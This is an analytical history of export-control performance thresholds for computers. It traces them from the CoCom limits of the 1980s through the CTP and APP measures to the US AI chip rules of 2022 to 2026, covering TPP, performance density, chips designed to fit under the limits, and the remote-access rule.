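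The next class followed eighteen months later. On 18 July 1989 the US commerce secretary, Robert Mosbacher, announced the release of desktop machines such as the Macintosh Plus, the IBM PS/2 and IBM PC-AT compatibles, as The Christian Science Monitor's *US Eases Curbs on Computer Exports to East Bloc* (1989) reported. The rule took effect on 15 August and allowed up to 39 million bits of main memory (about 4.9 megabytes), 34 times the limit for free export in the 1984 accord. The machines had to be stand-alone models for ordinary homes and offices, with no more than two microprocessors.

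In 1990 the members turned to larger machines. In February their executive committee told working groups to prepare looser controls on computers, telecommunications and machine tools by June. It also cut the time limit for considering individual sales from twelve weeks to eight (Hansard (1990)). On 2 May the White House (1990) proposed freeing computers with a processing data rate (PDR) of up to 275 million bits per second. Civilian buyers would get favourable treatment up to 550 million, the level that already applied to China.

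CoCom adopted the figure of 275 million in June, effective 1 July. Tech Monitor reported that this freed most personal computers up to those with Intel's 80386 processor, along with IBM's AS/400, Digital Equipment's MicroVAX 3000 and Control Data's Cyber 840. Exporters could apply for licences for systems of up to 1,000 million, including some large mainframes. At the June meeting, CoCom also accepted a British proposal to replace the whole Industrial List with a short "core list" of items of essential strategic significance (Hansard (1990)).

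CoCom's members, who numbered seventeen by then, including Australia, agreed on the contents of the core list on 23 May 1991. The list halved the existing controls, which had been cut by a third the year before, and was to take full effect on 1 September. The White House (1991) said that it ended controls on most of the computers the United States was then exporting. Tech Monitor reported that licences were no longer needed for Control Data's Cyber 960, minicomputers, workstations and 32-bit microcomputers, the last of which CoCom had forbidden for sale in 1984.

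### How long a fixed limit lasts

A simple calculation shows why a limit like those of 1984 could not last long. Suppose ordinary machines double in speed every T years, and negotiators set a limit at k times the speed of an ordinary machine at the time. Ordinary machines reach the limit after log2(k) doublings, which take T × log2(k) years. They reach a limit of eight times the original speed after three doublings, and a limit of sixteen times only T years later.

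According to the National Academies, a Sun workstation cost about $10,000 per million instructions per second in 1985, and its successor cost less than $750 for the same speed in 1990. These prices imply that a buyer got at least 13 times the speed for the same money after five years, a doubling at least every 16 months.

A comparison over a longer period gives a slower rate of growth. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2006) rated an Intel 386 processor at about 6 MTOPS, the unit that replaced the PDR. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, put new desktop computers of 2004 at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS. Measured from 1986, when the 386 reached desktop computers, speed doubled every 20 to 22 months.

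The table applies both rates to the 1984 limits. The ordinary machine is the imaginary 16-bit desktop computer used earlier to compare word lengths. It has a PDR of 5.7 million at the start of 1985.

| Limit, in millions of bits per second | k | Doublings | Overtaken, at 16 months per doubling | Overtaken, at 21 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (free export) | 0.35 | −1.5 | Before the accord | Before the accord |
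| 28 (national discretion) | 4.9 | 2.3 | Early 1988 | Early 1989 |
| 48 (favourable consideration) | 8.4 | 3.1 | Early 1989 | Mid-1990 |

The actual dates are close to these. The United States released AT-class machines from export control in 1989, and CoCom did the same for 80386 machines in 1990. The match is partly luck, because the desktop computer used here is hypothetical and prices are only an indirect guide to the speed of the machines people buy. But the result does not depend much on the starting speed. If the ordinary machine of 1985 had been twice as fast, each limit would have been overtaken 16 to 21 months sooner.

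The previous computer rules had lasted eight years, counting from the March 1976 list to the accord, or ten counting from President Nixon's 1974 decision. If computer speeds doubled every 16 months, a limit would have to start at 63 times the speed of ordinary machines to stay ahead of them for eight years, and at 178 times to stay ahead for ten. Even if speeds doubled every 21 months, the multiples would be 24 and 52. Nixon had only quadrupled the old ceiling. The 1976 rules lasted as long as they did only because the members could not agree on new ones.

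The difference between 28 and 48 million in the bargaining of 1982 to 1984 was about three quarters of a doubling, or a year of improvement at the formula's faster rate. The allies took more than two years to negotiate the accord and put it into effect, and in that time computers would have improved by a factor of about three.

### Faster machines, outside suppliers and the political opening

Between January 1985 and July 1990, the PDR limit for free export rose from 2 million to 275 million, a factor of 138. Computers became only about 17 times as fast in that period, assuming their speed doubled every 16 months. The remaining factor of eight reflects a change in what governments were willing to sell. The free limit was about a third of the speed of the imaginary desktop computer in 1985, and nearly three times the speed of an equivalent new machine by 1990.

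Supply from outside CoCom explains some of this change. Mosbacher based his 1989 decision on a "foreign availability finding", a formal ruling that the Soviet bloc could get comparable goods elsewhere. Physics Today's *Removing Controls on PCs Revives Worries on Exports* reports that he counted 70 vendors in eleven countries outside the committee. The vendors included firms in Taiwan, India, Brazil and China, and factories in Czechoslovakia and Hungary were already assembling some desktop computers.

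The next day, the defense secretary, Richard Cheney, called in reporters to object, arguing that the decision would give the Soviet military "significant capabilities they do not now possess". Mosbacher had good evidence that the bloc could obtain such computers, but it was harder to establish whether the bloc could obtain enough of them, which had been the Pentagon's main concern since 1984.

Under the U.S. *Export Administration Act of 1979*, as later amended, a finding that a product was available abroad could end its licence requirement. An exporter could allege foreign availability, and the commerce secretary had four months to decide. If he agreed, he could submit the case to CoCom for up to four more months, but the licence requirement had to end nine months after the allegation. The president could keep the control on national security grounds, but he then had to negotiate with the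 supplying countries to stop the supply. If he failed within six months, or eighteen with an extension, the control lapsed.

The National Academies' computer subpanel, which examined the AT decision, called the procedure "seriously flawed" in 1991. Terms such as "sufficient quantity" had no workable definition, so each department interpreted them to suit its own concerns. The subpanel also objected that officials looked for evidence that Eastern buyers were already using a product, when they could have removed controls on products that were about to become common.

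CoCom's own members were also becoming harder to restrain. In 1988 the British firm Simon-Carves signed a $450 million contract to build a plant in Yerevan, Soviet Armenia, that might produce 25,000 industrial microcomputers a year. American negotiators asked Britain to submit the contract to CoCom, but the British government refused, insisting that the technology was harmless.

The political opening in Eastern Europe had the most visible effect in 1990. At the February meeting, the United States insisted on tying the easing to democratic reforms, so that Hungary, Poland and Czechoslovakia would get better terms than the Soviet Union. Tech Monitor reported that the Europeans, led by West Germany and France, doubted that this could work. In June, after the three countries agreed to prevent re-exports, they gained favourable consideration for systems of up to 2,000 million bits per second,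 twice the level open to other buyers. CoCom also lifted controls on most exports to East Germany because the country was about to unite with West Germany.

These differences are the clearest evidence that politics had its own effect. The same mainframe was equally fast in Budapest and Moscow, and a factory in Taiwan could supply either city, so only the West's view of the two governments differed. According to the National Academies, many Europeans also wanted to help the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev and saw the East as a market.

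The political opening and the spread of technology reinforced each other, and the White House cited both when it announced the core list in 1991. The release of the PC XT depended little on politics, because the machine was five years old and its maker had replaced it. Outside supply was a strong reason for the AT decision, but the decision came a week after President Bush had promised Poland and Hungary more high-technology trade. The events of 1989 were the main reason for the jump to 275 million. Without them, CoCom would probably still have raised its computer limits, but later and by less.

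### Supercomputers and optical fibre

Supercomputers stayed under tight control throughout. The National Academies' subpanel explained that this was practical because the machines were large and heavy, few firms made them, and they needed the maker's help for years. Many also kept an internal record of who had used them. A government could therefore find a supercomputer and check on it after the sale, but it could not do the same for AT-class computers, of which manufacturers had produced well over a million.

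The purpose of the supercomputer controls was also changing. The United States and Japan, the main producers, had coordinated their sales to non-communist countries since 1984. In June 1991 the two governments agreed that the controls should above all prevent the spread of nuclear weapons and missiles (White House (1991)), a purpose that did not depend on the Cold War.

Optical fibre remained restricted for a different reason. The US National Security Agency argued that it would be harder to listen to calls on fibre than on older lines. In 1990 the three reforming countries gained access to fibre systems of up to 156 million bits per second, but the Soviet Union, Romania and Bulgaria did not. Washington blocked a plan by the telephone company US West to lay a $500 million fibre line across the Soviet Union, and Britain stopped a less advanced proposal from Cable & Wireless.

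The 1991 core list barely changed the controls on fibre and microwave radio. Officials cited Iraq's use of such technology in the Gulf War and promised to review the decision after a year. The American negotiator, Allan Wendt, told critics that the equipment CoCom had released met the Soviet Union's current needs. Tech Monitor pointed out that the Soviets would have to rely on telephone technology more than ten years old.

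### Composite theoretical performance

In the early 1990s, governments replaced the PDR with composite theoretical performance (CTP). CTP dealt with many of the faults Lawrence had described, especially in the treatment of parallel machines. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration, which then ran export licensing, set out the three-step method in *Computers* (1994).

The exporter first calculates a rate, R, for each part of the computer that does arithmetic. For fixed-point arithmetic, R is 1 divided by three times the addition time. For floating-point arithmetic, R is 1 divided by the addition time or the multiplication time, whichever is shorter. If the times are in microseconds, R is in millions of operations per second.

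The second step adjusts the rate for the length of the numbers. The exporter multiplies R by L, where L = 1/3 + (word length ÷ 96). A 64-bit operation counts in full, a 32-bit operation as two thirds and a 16-bit operation as half. Instruction length, which had strongly affected the PDR, no longer matters.

The imaginary minicomputer with a PDR of 15.2 million takes 2 microseconds for a 16-bit fixed-point addition and 6 microseconds for a 32-bit floating-point addition. The fixed-point result is 1 ÷ (3 × 2) × 1/2, or 0.08. The floating-point result is 1 ÷ 6 × 2/3, or 0.11. The machine's performance is the higher figure, 0.11 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS).

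The third step combines the processors. The fastest counts in full, and each additional processor that shares its memory counts at 75 per cent. Unlike the PDR, CTP also adds processors with separate memories if special hardware connects them. These count at no more than 75 per cent for the 2nd to 32nd processors, 60 per cent for the 33rd to 64th, 45 per cent for the 65th to 256th and 30 per cent after that. These percentages generally fall further if the connection carries less than 20 million bytes per second.

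This largely removed the anomaly in Lawrence's example, in which the rules for China would have allowed a machine with sixteen processors but blocked one with two of the same processors. With fast connections, the sixteen now count as 12.25 times one processor (1 + 15 × 0.75) and the two count as 1.75 times, so the larger machine has seven times the rating of the smaller one.

The new method also specified that a pipeline be rated by its speed once full, and it covered processors that did only logical operations. It did not add together the performance of computers that a buyer connected through an ordinary local network. This gap was small in the early 1990s because most powerful computers were still single machines, but it became large when users learned to build clusters from cheap computers.

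### American thresholds from 1994 to 2002

The United States proposed easing the computer levels on 30 September 1993, and CoCom's members agreed to the first increases under the new measure on 5 October (Hansard 1993). The 1984 accord had taken them almost two years. The American rule of February 1994 accordingly freed computers of up to 260 MTOPS for most destinations.

The same rule raised the US threshold for a supercomputer from 195 to 1,500 MTOPS. The United States had wanted 2,000, but Japan would not go above 1,500. The Commerce Department had adopted the figure of 195 only two years earlier. Ten years later, an ordinary desktop computer had at least four times the performance that defined a supercomputer in 1994.

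CoCom ended in 1994. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced it in 1996, kept common lists but gave no member a veto over another's sales. The United States now set many of its levels alone. In *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996), the Bureau of Export Administration dropped the term "supercomputer" and divided the world into four tiers. Western Europe and Japan could buy any computer without an individual licence. Countries such as South Korea and Hungary needed a licence for computers above 10,000 MTOPS.

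Russia, China, India and about fifty other countries formed the third tier. Any buyer there could get machines of up to 2,000 MTOPS without a licence, but only civilian buyers could get machines of 2,000 to 7,000 MTOPS without one. States that the US government accused of supporting terrorism formed the fourth tier and remained under the strictest rules. The table shows how the upper limit for civilian buyers in the third tier changed.

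| Announcement or rule | Limit without an individual licence, in MTOPS |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

Over these six years the limit doubled every 15 months on average, close to the pace at which Sun workstations improved in the 1980s. But it did not move for three and a half years and then rose 27-fold in two and a half. The last increase reportedly followed the arrival of Intel's Itanium processor. A popular server with 32 of these chips was rated at 190,000 MTOPS, so the government had in effect set the limit to match a product that American firms wanted to sell.

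A separate threshold determined which computers the main computer entries covered. In March 2002 the United States raised it from 6,500 MTOPS, which a single Itanium had reached, to 28,000 MTOPS. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of the Wassenaar Arrangement List of Dual-Use Items Revisions* (2002) explains that the change implemented a decision the Wassenaar members had made on 1 December 2000. At a rate of one doubling every 16 months, computers had become almost twice as fast in the fifteen months between the decision and the change.

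### Adjusted peak performance

By then CTP had faults too. Inexpensive processors had gained multimedia instructions that performed several short operations at once. Suppose a processor can do either one 64-bit addition or four 16-bit additions in a cycle. The 64-bit addition counts as 1, but the four short ones count as 4 × 1/2, or 2. The short additions therefore double the processor's rating, although they don't speed up 64-bit scientific calculations. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the successor to the Bureau of Export Administration, found that CTP overstated the scientific performance of processors with such instructions by as much as a factor of two.

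CTP also gave clusters of ordinary processors ratings comparable to those of vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to a long list of numbers. The US government considered vector machines more important for national security because they ran some important programs much more efficiently.

Adjusted peak performance (APP), which the Wassenaar members agreed on in December 2005 and the United States adopted in April 2006, addresses both faults. The exporter counts the 64-bit floating-point additions and multiplications that each processor can complete in a cycle and multiplies the count by the number of cycles per second. This gives the processor's rate, R. Each rate then receives a weight, W:

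APP = W1 × R1 + W2 × R2 + ... + Wn × Rn

The weight is 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other. The result is in weighted teraflops (WT), or trillions of weighted operations per second. To count as a vector processor, a chip must have at least eight registers that each hold at least 64 long numbers, so an ordinary desktop chip, which has shorter vectors, does not qualify. The measure excludes operations on shorter numbers, which the later measure for AI chips includes.

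A computer with 120 processors, each completing four operations per cycle at 2 billion cycles per second, has a total rate of 0.96 trillion operations per second. Its APP is 0.29 WT with ordinary processors and 0.86 WT with vector processors, so only the vector machine would have exceeded the new limit of 0.75 WT.

The choice of 0.75 again depended partly on what buyers could already get. The bureau pointed to clusters that Chinese users had built from ordinary parts and that ranked among the 500 fastest computers in the world. APP still did not count computers joined by a local network, so buyers could continue to build such clusters. Its main advantage was concentrating the controls on specialised machines, which a government had a better chance of tracking.

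Some critics had wanted to give up performance measures entirely. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, argued in 2001 that no single figure could describe a computer whose power came from a network. Officials had also considered counting processors or including the speed of memory and connections. The bureau rejected these ideas because they were hard to define or required even more confidential data from manufacturers.

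### Attempts at automatic revision

Many people saw that a fixed limit would need constant revision, and Congress had provided for this. Under section 5(g) of the Export Administration Act, titled "Indexing", regulations "may, where appropriate, provide for annual increases in the performance levels" of controlled goods. The act also requires the commerce secretary to review every item on the American list at least once a year.

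These provisions did not raise the computer limits automatically. The clause on annual increases was optional, any department could object to a removal, and an American law could not raise a CoCom limit without the other members' consent. In 1991 the National Academies' subpanel still described the supercomputer threshold, 100 million floating-point operations per second, as static. Experts expected desktop computers to pass it that year, which would increase the number of sites to police from a few hundred to tens of thousands.

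CoCom's own reform was also too slow for computers. From 1985 the members reviewed a quarter of their list each year, so each entry normally came up for review every four years. With speeds doubling every 16 months, computers became eight times as fast between reviews. A member could ask for an earlier review of a particular entry, according to the National Academies' *Glossary*, but all members still had to agree to any change.

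A more radical idea was the sunset provision, under which a control would end automatically unless the members agreed to renew it. Because the committee decided unanimously, a single government could then have removed an item by refusing to renew the control. The United States, usually the strictest member, might have hesitated for that reason.

The subpanel proposed a milder version for the American system, one that agencies could override. A product costing $1 million or more might stay under control for ten years, and one costing $4,000 or less for two years. The subpanel excluded manufacturing equipment, partly because factories used it for much longer.

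The subpanel also wanted officials to consider a relative limit, which would cover a fixed percentage of the most powerful computers in the world. Such a limit would rise with the market, so it could not become obsolete as the 1984 limits had. But it would also treat military value as relative, even though a computer fast enough to design a warhead remains fast enough when better ones appear. Engineers designed the US military's F-22 fighter, for example, on a Cray supercomputer of 958 MTOPS, about a quarter of the power of later mass-produced multiprocessor chips.

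The United States relied on scheduled reviews. In 1993 officials expected to revisit the computer levels within 18 to 24 months, and they roughly kept to that schedule with the rule of January 1996. The rule's figure of 7,000 MTOPS was a forecast of the performance that would be widely available within two years.

The next revision was due in early 1998, but the government postponed it. Russia had evaded the rules to obtain American computers for a nuclear weapons laboratory, and China was accused of stealing nuclear and missile secrets. According to RFE/RL's *Russia* (1999), officials feared that Congress would block any relaxation until the scandals had passed. By July 1999 they expected a laptop to exceed the limit for sales to the Russian military before the end of the year.

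President Clinton's administration then promised to review the levels every six months. This worked for a time, as the increases of 2000 and January 2001 show. But a 1997 law required the president to justify to Congress any increase in the third tier's notification level, and then wait 180 days before it took effect. In *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000), the Bureau of Export Administration raised the licence limit at once but could not raise the notification level until the following February. At a doubling every 16 months, computers became about 30 per cent faster during each 180-day wait. Congress cut the period to 60 days in October 2000, but in 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing the law.

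The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, also criticized the frequent reviews. It found that officials had raised the levels because computers were widely available, without determining which military uses they needed to prevent. This objection was serious because limits that only follow the market will eventually allow the export of any computer, whatever an adversary could do with it. The officials could reply that controlling a widely available machine would not have prevented its military use either.

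Some limits went unrevised for years. One section of the American regulations exempted controlled computers of up to 500 MTOPS from a special review for countries accused of supporting terrorism. After the main control level rose above 500 MTOPS in 1998, no controlled computer could qualify for the exemption. Officials repeatedly overlooked the figure and corrected it only in 2006. Another limit, of 6 MTOPS, had applied to Iran and Syria since at least 1994. In 2006 the bureau converted it to 0.00001 WT, which was still the performance of an Intel 386.

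## Performance thresholds in today's AI chip rules

Adjusted peak performance counts only 64-bit arithmetic, while AI chips mostly compute with numbers of 16 bits or fewer. In October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set a separate limit for these chips, aimed at China. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) introduced controls on advanced chips, computers containing them and some chipmaking equipment. The US government has changed the chip rules repeatedly since then, and their main measure is now total processing performance (TPP), which, like the PDR, combines a speed with a number of bits.

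### The first limits, October 2022

A chip came under the 2022 limit only if it met two tests. Its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the operation, had to be at least 4,800. Its connections also had to carry at least 600 gigabytes per second to and from other chips. Companies train large AI models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so a chip with slow connections is less useful for that work.

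The rule covered sales to China, and officials were to presume they would refuse a licence, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022). Chips with as little as 8 trillion operations per second went into a separate, much more lenient entry.

The two limits seem to have been set to cover one product, Nvidia's A100, which had been on sale since 2020. Its connections carried exactly 600 gigabytes per second, and its score on the first test was 4,992, 4 per cent above the limit.

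### TPP and performance density

BIS revised the limits a year later, in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It dropped the test of connection speed, kept the figure of 4,800 and restated the calculation as TPP. The formula appears in the text of the chip entry, 3A090, which BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) reprints:

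TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate operations the chip can perform per second, in trillions, added up over all its processing units. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third, which is the basic step in running a neural network. The formula contains a 2 because manufacturers count this step as two operations in their published speeds. If a chip handles several bit lengths, the exporter uses the one that gives the highest TPP.

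The choice of bit length often doesn't affect a chip's TPP. The A100 performs 156 trillion multiply-accumulates per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 156 × 16, or 4,992. It is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which are half as long, so its TPP is the same.

The 2023 rule also introduced performance density, which Compute Law Blog defines as TPP divided by the area of the die in square millimetres. The die is the piece of silicon that holds the circuits. Both measures in the table are calculated from Nvidia's published speeds, assuming that the H20, which Nvidia designed for China, has the same die size as the H100.

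| Chip | Multiply-accumulates on 16-bit numbers, trillions per second | TPP | Die area, square millimetres | Performance density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 156 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 |
| H100 | 494.5 | 15,824 | 814 | 19.4 |
| H20 | 74 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 |

The result for the H100 agrees with a figure from a later rule. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* equates a national quota of 790 million TPP with roughly 50,000 high-end chips, or about 15,800 TPP each.

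For chips designed or marketed for data centres, the 2023 rule combined the two measures as follows.

| TPP | Performance density | Treatment of a sale to China |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence, with refusal presumed |
| 1,600 to 4,800 | 5.92 or more | Licence, with refusal presumed |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Advance notice to BIS, which had 25 days to object |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | 3.2 to 5.92 | Advance notice to BIS, which had 25 days to object |
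| Any other combination | | Free under this entry |

According to Baker McKenzie, the density limit was meant to stop buyers from connecting many small chips to match one restricted chip. If a manufacturer split the A100's design into two equal chips, each would have a TPP of 2,496, well below the 4,800 limit, but would still need a licence because its density would remain 6.0. Four equal chips would each have a TPP of 1,248 and escape control, because the density limits apply only to chips with a TPP of at least 1,600. The buyer would then have to connect four times as many chips as with the A100.

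### Chips designed to fit under the limits

Nvidia responded to the 2022 rule by slowing its chips' connections. The A800 was an A100 with connections of 400 gigabytes per second, and the H800 was an H100 with a similar reduction. The rule restricted only chips that met both its TPP and connection-speed thresholds, so Nvidia could sell the H800 in China even though its TPP was more than three times the limit. In 2023, BIS said that chips below the 2022 limits were still useful for training AI models, Export Compliance Daily reported. Once BIS removed the connection test, TPP alone was enough to restrict both chips.

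Nvidia then designed the H20. Its TPP of 2,368 is 1.3 per cent below 2,400, the level at which a density of 1.6 would have triggered control. The lower TPP level of 1,600 applied only to chips with a density of at least 3.2. A large die makes a chip more expensive to manufacture, but it also kept the H20's density below 3.2. On a die smaller than 740 square millimetres, the same processor would have needed advance notice.

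The H20 was slow at arithmetic but had fast memory. It could read 4,000 gigabytes per second from memory, against 3,350 for the H100, and its connections to other chips were as fast as the H100's. When a finished AI model answers a question, the chip running it often spends more time waiting for data from memory than calculating. The H20 could do this work well with only 15 per cent of the H100's TPP, so TPP understated its value, much as the PDR had understated the value of some parallel machines.

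SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* described rising production targets for the H20 and a planned successor, the B20, although Nvidia earned less on each of these chips than on the restricted H200 and B200. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China. In July the government said it would grant such licences.

The TPP limit of 4,800 applied even to gaming hardware such as Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card, which had a TPP of about 5,285. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the RTX 4090 D, with 11 per cent fewer processing cores and a TPP of about 4,707. The rule does not cover this card because it exempts chips under 4,800 that are not designed or marketed for data centres.

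### Changes from 2024 to December 2026

BIS corrected errors in the 2023 rule in April 2024. That December, it added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory next to the processor in an AI chip, according to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024).

Two more rules followed in January 2025. One of them, the AI Diffusion Rule, would have required licences worldwide and given most countries a quota of 790 million TPP. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce this rule.

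The other rule applied to the factories that make and package chips. They had to presume that an advanced chip was restricted unless an approved designer vouched for its performance, or the factory or an approved packager confirmed that it had fewer than 30 billion transistors. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, this figure was to rise to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029 (the text gives no figure for 2028). In the Export Administration Act, Congress had permitted scheduled increases of this kind for computer limits. The increase in the chip rule applied only to the presumption, and the TPP limits have no schedule.

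The largest relaxation began on 8 December 2025, when President Trump said that Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X could go to China in return for a 25 per cent fee to the US government, as Pillsbury reports. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the policy into effect on 15 January. A chip with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second still needs a licence for China, but officials now judge each application on its merits instead of presuming refusal.

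The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 and a memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a memory bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second. The new TPP limit is less than 1 per cent above that of the MI325X, the faster of the two products it was meant to allow. Similarly, the American limit of 2002 matched the performance of a server with 32 Itanium chips.

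The exporter has to meet several conditions:

- American customers must not wait longer for their orders because of the sale.
- Shipments of a product to China and Macau must not exceed half of what customers in the United States have received.
- An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment in the United States.
- The buyer must screen its own customers and prevent unauthorised people from using the chips remotely.

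Even so, BIS expected only about 100 more applications a year. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, a brief from an AI policy research institute, estimates that the cap would allow about 890,000 chips. If all were H200s, their combined TPP would be about 14 billion, or 18 times the quota that the Diffusion Rule would have given a typical country. IAPS concludes that such sales would seriously strengthen Chinese AI and that some of the benefit would reach the military, because nobody can feasibly control who uses the chips. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, defended the change in a BIS statement by saying that controls "should evolve with changes in technology."

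Permission to export a chip does not guarantee a sale. On the day BIS released the rule, Roy (2026) reported in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* that David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, had said China was rejecting the H200.

The country rules changed too. In July 2026 BIS (2026) gave the government of the United Arab Emirates and approved companies there access to advanced chips without a licence. In November, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) introduced a licence requirement for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considered likely places for chips to be diverted. The rule makes an exception for American companies that operate in these countries. It also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule.

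In December 2026, the 2023 performance levels still determined whether a data-centre chip needed a licence. The higher levels introduced in January 2026 affected only how officials treated licence applications for China.

### The comparison with 1984

The 1984 accord and today's chip rules both use one main performance measure and add secondary limits. The accord supplemented the PDR with limits on memory and disks, and the chip rules supplement TPP with performance density and memory bandwidth. Regulators needed the extra limits because a computer or chip could be slow by the main measure but valuable for other reasons.

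Both also rely on descriptive terms to settle borderline cases. "Designed or marketed for use in datacenters" serves the same purpose as "ruggedized" did in 1984 and has a similar weakness. A gaming card calculates equally well in a data centre, so the test depends on the maker's intentions and advertising. But officials can check an advertisement more easily than they could judge ruggedness.

The middle bands are even more alike. Favourable consideration in 1984 meant a 30-day review, and the 2023 chip rule gave BIS 25 days to object to a chip in its middle band. Any of fifteen governments could object in 1984, but only American agencies could in 2023. The 2026 case-by-case band is stricter, since it has no deadline that leads to approval and the exporter bears the burden of proof.

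Faster products put pressure on both sets of limits, but governments at first responded in opposite ways. In the 1980s they raised the limits as ordinary computers caught up with them. In 2023 American officials tightened the rules because the new products were substitutes for restricted chips rather than ordinary goods that had improved. The exception was the RTX 4090, a consumer product that exceeded a limit based on the best data-centre chip of 2020. The rule offered the 25-day procedure for such products. The relaxation of 2026 looks more like 1990, with a limit set by what American companies wanted to sell.

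### One government and a few manufacturers

The United States sets the chip thresholds largely by itself. It also applies them to many chips made abroad, under the foreign direct product rule, which covers certain foreign goods made with American technology. A factory in Taiwan may therefore need an American licence for a chip it makes for a Chinese customer, whatever Taiwan's law requires.

Japan and the Netherlands restricted exports of advanced chipmaking equipment in 2023, but it is much less clear that any ally has written the TPP limits into its own law. A September 2024 rule (BIS 2024) offered easier treatment to destinations whose governments had put equivalent controls on the same items, but it mainly covered quantum computers and manufacturing technology.

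A practical reason for the difference is that Nvidia and AMD are American, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced chips they design. An ally without a competing chip would add little by copying the limit. But some of the essential manufacturing equipment comes from Dutch and Japanese companies, so Washington needs their governments' cooperation, much as it needed West Germany's and France's in CoCom. The best AI chips also lack the many independent suppliers that helped to free desktop computers from export controls in 1989.

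CoCom's history can support arguments both for and against unilateral US controls. When President Carter refused TASS a computer, a French company got the contract, which is the usual risk of a unilateral control. A member of Congress passed on a constituent's similar fear that the 2022 rule would lead foreign products, including Chinese ones, to replace American products. BIS replied that it shared the concern about unilateral controls, but it kept the controls in place.

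Other companies told BIS that foreign manufacturers might redesign their products to avoid American parts. This would weaken the foreign direct product rule over time, because the rule applies only where there is an American contribution.

The argument for acting alone is that it is faster. The 1984 accord took more than two years from the first talks to the final details, while the rule of November 2026 took effect three days after BIS filed it. BIS argued in 2023 that even a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile equipment and parts. A committee that required unanimity could hardly have avoided such a delay, and its members would have had more to lose than in the 1980s. CoCom's controls covered only a small part of Britain's trade with the East, whereas China is now one of the largest markets for chips and chipmaking equipment.

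On balance, the CoCom precedent supports joint controls on chipmaking equipment more than joint limits on finished chips. The delays of deciding by committee are worth accepting when one member could otherwise supply what another refuses to sell. For now, members could do that with some chipmaking machines but with hardly any of the chips.

### Renting what a company cannot buy

A Soviet institute needed the machine itself to use a VAX's computing power, but a Chinese company can use a computer in another country over the internet. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole* explains that until November 2026, a company that could not legally buy an advanced Nvidia chip could still rent time on one abroad.

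Malaysia was a popular location. According to ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, the country added around three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, about as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. Much of it was for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and other Chinese companies.

The November rule requires a licence to supply restricted chips to a data centre anywhere if the supplier knows the data centre will provide a significant amount of computing to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined TPP of 12 million. That is about 758 H100s, while a large training cluster has tens of thousands.

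Linked data centres count together if they share work as a single system. The old computer rules excluded ordinary networks, but the new rule can include them because it regulates the operator's service as well as the hardware. The operator has to know who its customers are and who owns those customers, which is harder to establish than a chip's speed.

The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products that a website shows its users. Chips used to recommend videos in the evening can train a model overnight, so the exemption may need as much interpretation as "embedded" did in 1985.

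Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or face future export restrictions. BIS also made statements about the legality of earlier arrangements, and Morrison Foerster considers those statements contestable. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that customers and suppliers had delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of cloud business by early December.

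### Does a fixed limit deny more each year?

A fixed limit on sales to an adversary falls further behind the best chips every year, so it might deny the adversary more each year if the adversary has no other supply. Nvidia's chips allow a rough test of this. The B200's TPP in the table is about 36,000.

| Chip | Announced | Multiple of the 4,800 limit | H20s needed for the same TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
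| A100 | May 2020 | 1.04 | 2.1 |
| H100 | March 2022 | 3.3 | 6.7 |
| B200 | March 2024 | 7.5 | 15.2 |

TPP grew 7.2-fold in 46 months, doubling about every 16 months, the same pace as the Sun workstations of the late 1980s. Part of the growth came from putting two large dies into the B200. TPP per die doubled only every 25 months. By either measure, the first half of the claim holds, and a buyer who can get only H20s falls further behind with each generation.

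The buyer can partly make up for this by buying more chips. Fifteen H20s have about the same TPP as one B200, but they need about 6,000 watts, compared with 1,000 for the B200, and are harder to coordinate. The limit therefore works less like a ban than like a growing added expense for computing, and a country with cheap electricity can bear more of it.

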